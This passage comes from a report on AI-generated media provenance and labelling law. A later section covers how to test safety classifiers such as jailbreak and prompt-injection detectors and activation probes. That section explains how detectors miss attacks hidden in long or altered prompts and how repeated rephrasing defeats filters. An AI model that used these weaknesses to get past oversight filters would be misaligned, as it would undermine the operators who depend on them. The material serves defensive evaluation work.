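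These conditions were favourable, because the test files came from large companies that have promised to tag their output. The audits can't show why a label was missing. The generator may have added no record, or the platform may have deleted the record or read it without showing it. Because the audits used synthetic media, they also don't show how often platforms keep the record of a real photograph.

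Viewers who want to check a file themselves may not do much better. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports 243 tests of the tools that generator companies provide for recognising their own output. Seven of the companies seemed to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the tools tested correctly identified all the images from its own company's generator.

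TikTok's tool looks for both C2PA metadata and watermarks. TikTok told EBU Spotlight that the tool may miss content if the metadata is gone, the watermark is damaged, or the content predates both.

### What the law requires of generators

The European Union and California have both made marking compulsory for generators, but they treat platforms very differently. Their main duties are:

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
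|---|---|---|
| Companies that offer generators | Mark output and provide a way to detect the mark, since 2 August 2026 | Add a hidden disclosure and provide a free checking tool, since 2 August 2026 |
| Professional users of generators | Visibly disclose deepfakes, since 2 August 2026 | No equivalent duty |
| Large platforms | None if they only distribute content | Detect and show records, and not knowingly strip them, from 1 January 2027 |
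| Makers of cameras and phones | None for ordinary recordings | Embed a record by default in new devices, from 1 January 2028 |

In the EU, a late amendment gave providers more time to add marks to generators already on the market before 2 August 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex sets the new deadline at 2 December 2026, so the duty now covers older systems too. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*.

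The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, and companies don't have to keep a full history of each file. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) accept metadata alone only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the vehicle. A C2PA record, which a screenshot can remove, therefore won't normally be enough on its own. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

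A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. The European Commission published it on 10 June 2026 and found it adequate on 8 July, and a board of member states' representatives agreed the next day, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. The code generally calls for generator companies to use several layers of marking, and the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

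California changed its law twice before most companies had adapted to it. The current text, Senate Bill 1000 (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026), took effect on 30 September 2026. It removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now covers any generator that the public in California can use. Where technically feasible, the hidden disclosure must name the company and the system, give the time and a unique identifier, and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

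The bill also lets a company send users to another firm's checking tool if that tool can read the company's disclosures, so a company without its own tool is not necessarily breaking the law (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

Both laws exempt small edits. The EU guidelines list sharpening, noise reduction and minor colour changes, and California's list is similar. As a result, fewer real photographs should carry an AI mark because of light retouching, but a picture without a mark may still have been edited with an AI tool.

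Marking is still hard to enforce for open models. The EU exempts companies that release only a model rather than a complete system, though the Commission encourages them to build in marking. From January 2027, California will prohibit websites that offer generators for download from knowingly offering any that don't add the disclosure. Neither rule stops people from switching off the marking step on their own computers.

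The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes visibly doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, and the guidelines give deepfakes that individuals post on social media as an example. The company behind the generator must still mark the file, but someone who spreads a hoax this way needn't label it under the Act.

### What the law requires of platforms

A mark or record helps ordinary viewers only if the platform keeps it. Under the EU guidelines, a platform that only distributes other people's content has no Article 50 duties. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and other EU laws may impose duties.

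The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) goes further. From 1 January 2027, it covers social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. These services must detect records that follow a widely adopted standard, tell users whether a record is available, and let them inspect it. They may not knowingly strip such records where it is technically feasible to keep them.

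The bill doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA is the obvious candidate for such a standard. A company's private watermark may not count, so a platform might be able to comply without checking for SynthID. The bill doesn't require a platform to sign a new record after resizing a picture. The platform could instead link to the original record, which would tell users where the picture came from, but they couldn't check the copy on their screen.

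The bill excludes telecommunications services, so phone companies have no duty to look for a record of origin when an ordinary call carries a cloned voice.

The chairs of the group that drafted the EU's marking rules described them as aligned with California's, in a statement published in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. That is a fair description of the rules for generators, but only California will require platforms to pass on the information about origin.

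### Should cameras sign everything?

If generators can't be relied on to mark fakes, cameras could record the origin of real pictures. The main advantage is that such a record doesn't depend on what generators can do, so a signature from an uncompromised camera is as trustworthy after a new image model comes out as it was before. Compression can remove the signature but can't turn it into evidence of a fake. A signature would have helped with the photograph that Mitch McConnell's office released.

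The record can also expose the person who made the file. California's rules for cameras require the manufacturer's name, the model and the time, but not the owner's name or the location. But a certificate can still lead back to an account. Nikon requires users of its service to register, so an authority that obtained the company's records might be able to identify an anonymous witness from a signed photograph. Senate Bill 1000 addresses a related danger with generators by requiring the company to warn users, before they add personal information to a file's record, that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation.

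People with older phones, or in countries that manufacturers don't serve, will be the last to benefit from signed records. California's requirement covers only models first produced for sale from 2028, so today's phones will go on taking unsigned pictures for years. Nikon's service also isn't available in every country.

People who take real pictures without a signed record could be worse off once signing spreads. Suppose half of all disputed pictures are fake, no fake has a valid record, and 10% of real pictures do. A picture without a record then has a 53% chance of being fake, up from 50%. If 90% of real pictures have a record, the chance rises to 91%. An unsigned picture therefore looks more suspicious as signing becomes more common, even when it comes from a witness who used an old phone or switched the record off for safety.

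Default signing in every phone would therefore need a reliable off switch, and even then people wouldn't be protected from the suspicion. The case for signing is stronger when a known photographer sends files straight to a newsroom, court or insurer. The photographer can choose to sign, the recipient can check the original file, and no social network handles it along the way.

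## What does the gap teach about testing other safety classifiers?

A safety classifier is a model that screens prompts, outputs or uploads for harm. Some look for harmful content, such as hate speech or requests for help with a crime. Others look for attacks on a chatbot. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot break its safety rules, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the chatbot processes, such as an email or a web page. Many safety classifiers take the text as input. An activation probe uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes the text, so the probe takes little compute to run.

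Like media detectors, these classifiers learn from labelled examples, output a score and need a threshold. They can therefore fail in similar ways, and a test can look for each failure separately:

| Part of the test | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| Hold out whole sources and later dates | The classifier recognises familiar collections or old attacks |
| Give both classes the same form and processing | It relies on a shortcut |
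| Change one condition at a time and record which way scores move | It is biased towards one verdict, or loses evidence |
| Fix the threshold before testing | Its scores drift on new material |
| Report recall at a low false positive rate | It misses many attacks despite a high AUC |
| Keep a blind test set and renew it | It has memorised the test, or its developers have tuned it to the test |
| Report the worst condition beside the average | It fails on one language, source or length |

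### New sources and later dates

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained probes to recognise malicious ones. A probe on the language model Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when one whole dataset at a time was held out for testing. Across four language models, AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

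Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed specific to certain datasets hardly changed the AUC, and Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. The 0.912 also comes from ranking the scores of separately trained probes together, so part of the loss may reflect differences in how the probes scale them.

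Detectors' rankings are as unstable here as they were for images. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. The other two simulate AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, and the detector screens what each tool returns. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1% for five of the detectors:

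| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The rank correlation between detectors' scores on BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so a team that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would have learned almost nothing about how it ranked on AgentDojo.

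PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None contains an attack from the test, but they have the same form as the test inputs. The data also includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs was trained on none of these attacks, but it was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, and it led both agent benchmarks.

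The AgentDojo figures are less precise than they look. The test's 585 harmless outputs appear to be 195 outputs counted three times, once for each style of attack, so the 1% threshold depends on about two distinct outputs. PIGuard nevertheless raises too many false alarms. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, including a message that a password had been updated, and would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

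Testing a classifier on data from after its training period shows whether it can keep up with new attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues trained a detector on one month of 2023 prompts and tested it on the next nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The timeline is partly simulated, because the team sampled many of the jailbreaks according to their popularity on a website at the time.

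### The same form for both classes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate general instructions from published lists of harmful requests. The probes were about 99% accurate. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%, so the probes flagged most of these harmless questions. When GPT-4o rephrased the same questions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful requests.

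A text classifier can learn to rely on style, length or source if these differ between harmful and harmless prompts, just as an image detector can learn to rely on file format if photographs are stored as JPEGs and synthetic images as PNGs. Developers can apply a similar remedy by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same style, length and source. The pairs should also match in language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises a prompt's "unsafe" score, and its developers built their multilingual training data to remove it.

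### One change at a time

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of prompt length. They trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using mostly short prompts, and set the thresholds on separate data. They then placed harmful and harmless requests within large amounts of code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

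| How the probe combines its scores for tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average in any short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

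A worked example shows why length caused opposite errors. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 2, ordinary code averages −1, and the probe flags a prompt whose average is above 0. The request alone averages 2, but with 900,000 tokens of code around it the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it. A probe that uses the highest score avoids this dilution, but every added token is another chance for a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm, while a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains about nine such tokens and will almost certainly trigger one.

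Training on long prompts fixed most of the problem but took 22 times the resources. The probe that averaged scores within short windows did nearly as well without training on long prompts.

Small changes to the input can also weaken a classifier, and a test that reports only AUC can miss the damage. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added common typing errors to prompts, about three characters per message. Their probe's AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

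Testers should record score shifts separately for harmful and harmless inputs, as BIAS-ID does for images, to distinguish bias from lost evidence.

### Fixed thresholds and few false alarms

Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs that the test scored, so the results show how well a detector could do with a threshold fitted to the test. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, instead set three detectors' thresholds at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary prompts and kept those thresholds for other material. One test used documents containing hidden instructions that would change how a chatbot answered, for example by making it reply in code. Another used only harmless prompts containing words common in attacks.

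| Detector | Ordinary prompts: attacks missed | Documents: attacks missed | Documents: harmless ones flagged | Harmless prompts with suspicious words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 53.2% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 83.7% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged harmless documents more often than documents containing attacks. None of the three kept its false positive rate at 1%.

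Biswas set the thresholds using only 399 harmless prompts, so about four prompts determined each threshold. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, the threshold was 0.004. Liu found that the same model flagged only 0.6% of AgentDojo's clean outputs at the default threshold of 0.5. The high false positive rates are therefore partly due to the low thresholds needed to catch even half of the ordinary attacks.

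Some classifiers can't run usefully at a low false positive rate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Almost all its scores were 0 or 1, which left little room to adjust the threshold, and at a false positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) follows much of this protocol to test its own detector. It uses a single threshold for 16 benchmarks, with a false positive rate of at most 1%, and holds out whole datasets. But it seems to choose the threshold on the same predictions it reports, so setting it on separate data would be a stricter test.

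Recall and the false positive rate also make it easier to compare tests where harm is common with tests where it is rare. In *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues tested hate speech filters on 240,000 randomly chosen tweets. The filters' average precision was 9.4%, compared with 40% on academic datasets. But average precision depends on how common hate speech is in the test data, and only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, so a filter with the same recall and false positive rate on both would still score lower on the tweets.

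Rarity probably explains only part of the drop. On average, about a third of the best filters' 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful. Tests made up mainly of clear hate and ordinary conversation would contain few such posts.

### Blind tests and worst cases

Public test sets lose their value once developers train on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten classifiers and found a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks. The paper suggests that the developers' training data may have contained the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove overlap with the training data.

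In a more extreme case, *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right, on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on an unseen set. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation, but ProtectAI v2 was built to detect prompt injections, and the unseen set tests for harmful requests. It also caught no harmful requests in Fomin's tests, so it may have scored zero because the set tested a task it wasn't built for.

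A blind test set avoids the first problem if its owner keeps the prompts private and runs the classifier for the developers. Repeated use still leaks information because developers keep the changes that raise the score. The owner therefore has to add new prompts regularly.

Averages can hide a serious failure even on a well-made test. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tried to improve probes on unseen datasets by adding a short instruction after each prompt. Asking the language model to classify the prompt raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points. Asking it only to read the message carefully lowered the average on Llama by just 0.4 points, but gains on other datasets masked a drop from 0.83 to 0.63 on Mosscap.

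An average across languages can also hide poor performance in some of them. In *HateDay*, the best filters' average precision was 23.1% for European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that classifiers scored highest in English and calls English results a "deceptive ceiling".

### Testing an imagined prompt filter

Suppose a developer builds a filter to detect jailbreaks in messages to a shop's chatbot. On a random split of data from its training sources, the filter catches 96% of harmful messages with a 1% false positive rate.

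For a stricter test, the developer retrains the filter on messages from before July. The developer then sets its threshold on 10,000 harmless messages from other sources, so that it flags 100 of them. The test set contains 5,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful messages from two further sources, all dating from after July and in the same format. The developer also makes three altered copies of the whole set. One has typing errors, one has 20 pages of harmless text added to every message, and one is a Swahili translation. All the figures are invented:

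| Test | Mean score shift, harmless | Mean score shift, harmful | False positive rate | Recall | Recall if the threshold were reset to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | – | – | 1% | 96% | 96% |
| New sources, later dates | – | – | 2% | 74% | 68% |
| The same, with typing errors | 0.00 | −0.08 | 2% | 62% | 55% |
| The same, with 20 added pages | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.2% | 9% | 14% |
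| The same, in Swahili | +0.22 | +0.06 | 21% | 81% | 40% |

The added pages hide nearly all the attacks, and a new threshold would recover few of them. The filter needs either long training examples or a design that doesn't average over the whole message.

The filter has higher recall in Swahili than in English, but it also gives harmless messages much higher scores and blocks one in five of them, because it uses the language itself as a sign of harm. Reporting only recall would make this look like an improvement. Raising the threshold for Swahili would cut recall to 40%, so the developer needs harmful and harmless Swahili messages that match in other respects.

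Over the four new conditions, recall averages about 57% and the false positive rate about 6%. A reader can't tell from these averages that recall falls to 9% in one condition and that the filter blocks 21% of harmless messages in another.

If the chatbot receives 200,000 messages a day, of which 200 are harmful, the operator would expect from the original test that the filter will catch 192 and raise about 2,000 false alarms. At the rates for new sources and later dates, the operator should instead expect it to catch 148 and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be right.

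To check for a shortcut, the developer rewrites 500 harmful messages so that they ask for something harmless in the same style. The filter flags 180 of them, or 36%, compared with 2% of ordinary harmless messages, so it is relying partly on style.

The developer then makes several changes to the filter, which raise recall on the English test set from 74% to 88%. A colleague has meanwhile collected a new set of harmful messages and kept it private. The old version catches 70% of them and the new version 71%. Most of the apparent 14-point improvement therefore came from tuning to the English test set. Without the old version's score on the private set, the new version's 71% could have meant that the private messages were harder.

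### Where the comparison breaks down

A chatbot's operator receives each prompt exactly as the user sent it, whereas a picture may have passed through several apps that erased the evidence of its origin. Typing errors or 20 extra pages may confuse a classifier, but the harmful request is still in the prompt, so these failures should be easier to repair than those caused by heavy compression. When David and colleagues applied their probe to the language model's state a few tokens after the typing errors, they recovered all but 0.6 points of the lost recall.

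The operator also controls the system around the classifier. Liu removed the field labels from tool outputs before PIGuard read them, which cut false positives from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly affected recall. Kramár and colleagues used a larger model only for the roughly 8% of prompts that their probe was unsure about. This seemed to reduce errors further, though the uncertainty was wide. A media detector usually has only the file, and its developer can't change how strangers process it.

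Retraining can be fast too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at the security company Sangfor that adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the earlier manual process. The system generates its own training examples, and people spend about two hours confirming the threat and preparing material. It handled 14 of 15 new threats over two months. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week on its own verdicts, which cut misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They warn that this works only while attacks change gradually.

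Even when a filter can be retrained quickly, it still needs testing, because the operator first has to notice the failure. Before retraining, Sangfor's filter caught only 42.6% of harmful messages in a new category about gambling, but it flagged 66.9% of harmless messages that used role-play. Making it stricter or more lenient for all messages would have fixed one problem and worsened the other. Operators can see the traffic but may not know which verdicts were wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) addresses this situation, where the evaluator has no labelled examples from live use.

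People can also find it harder to agree on the correct labels for other safety classifiers. Whether a camera recorded a scene is a matter of fact, but whether a tweet is hateful or a cybersecurity question is dangerous depends on a policy and often on context. Part of a classifier's apparent error on a new dataset may come from that dataset defining harm differently.

The biggest difference between media detectors and other safety classifiers may be the opponents they face. Much of the damage to media isn't meant to fool a detector, because social networks compress real and synthetic pictures alike. But someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime can rewrite a request after every refusal. If a filter catches 74% of attempts and each attempt is independent, at least one of ten will get through about 95% of the time. In practice, attempts from one person are related, and the operator can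 suspend an account after several flags. Even so, a test on fixed prompts overestimates how well the filter will do against a determined user. Fomin says that holding out whole datasets measures how a classifier handles unfamiliar material, and that developers need separate tests for people who adapt to it.
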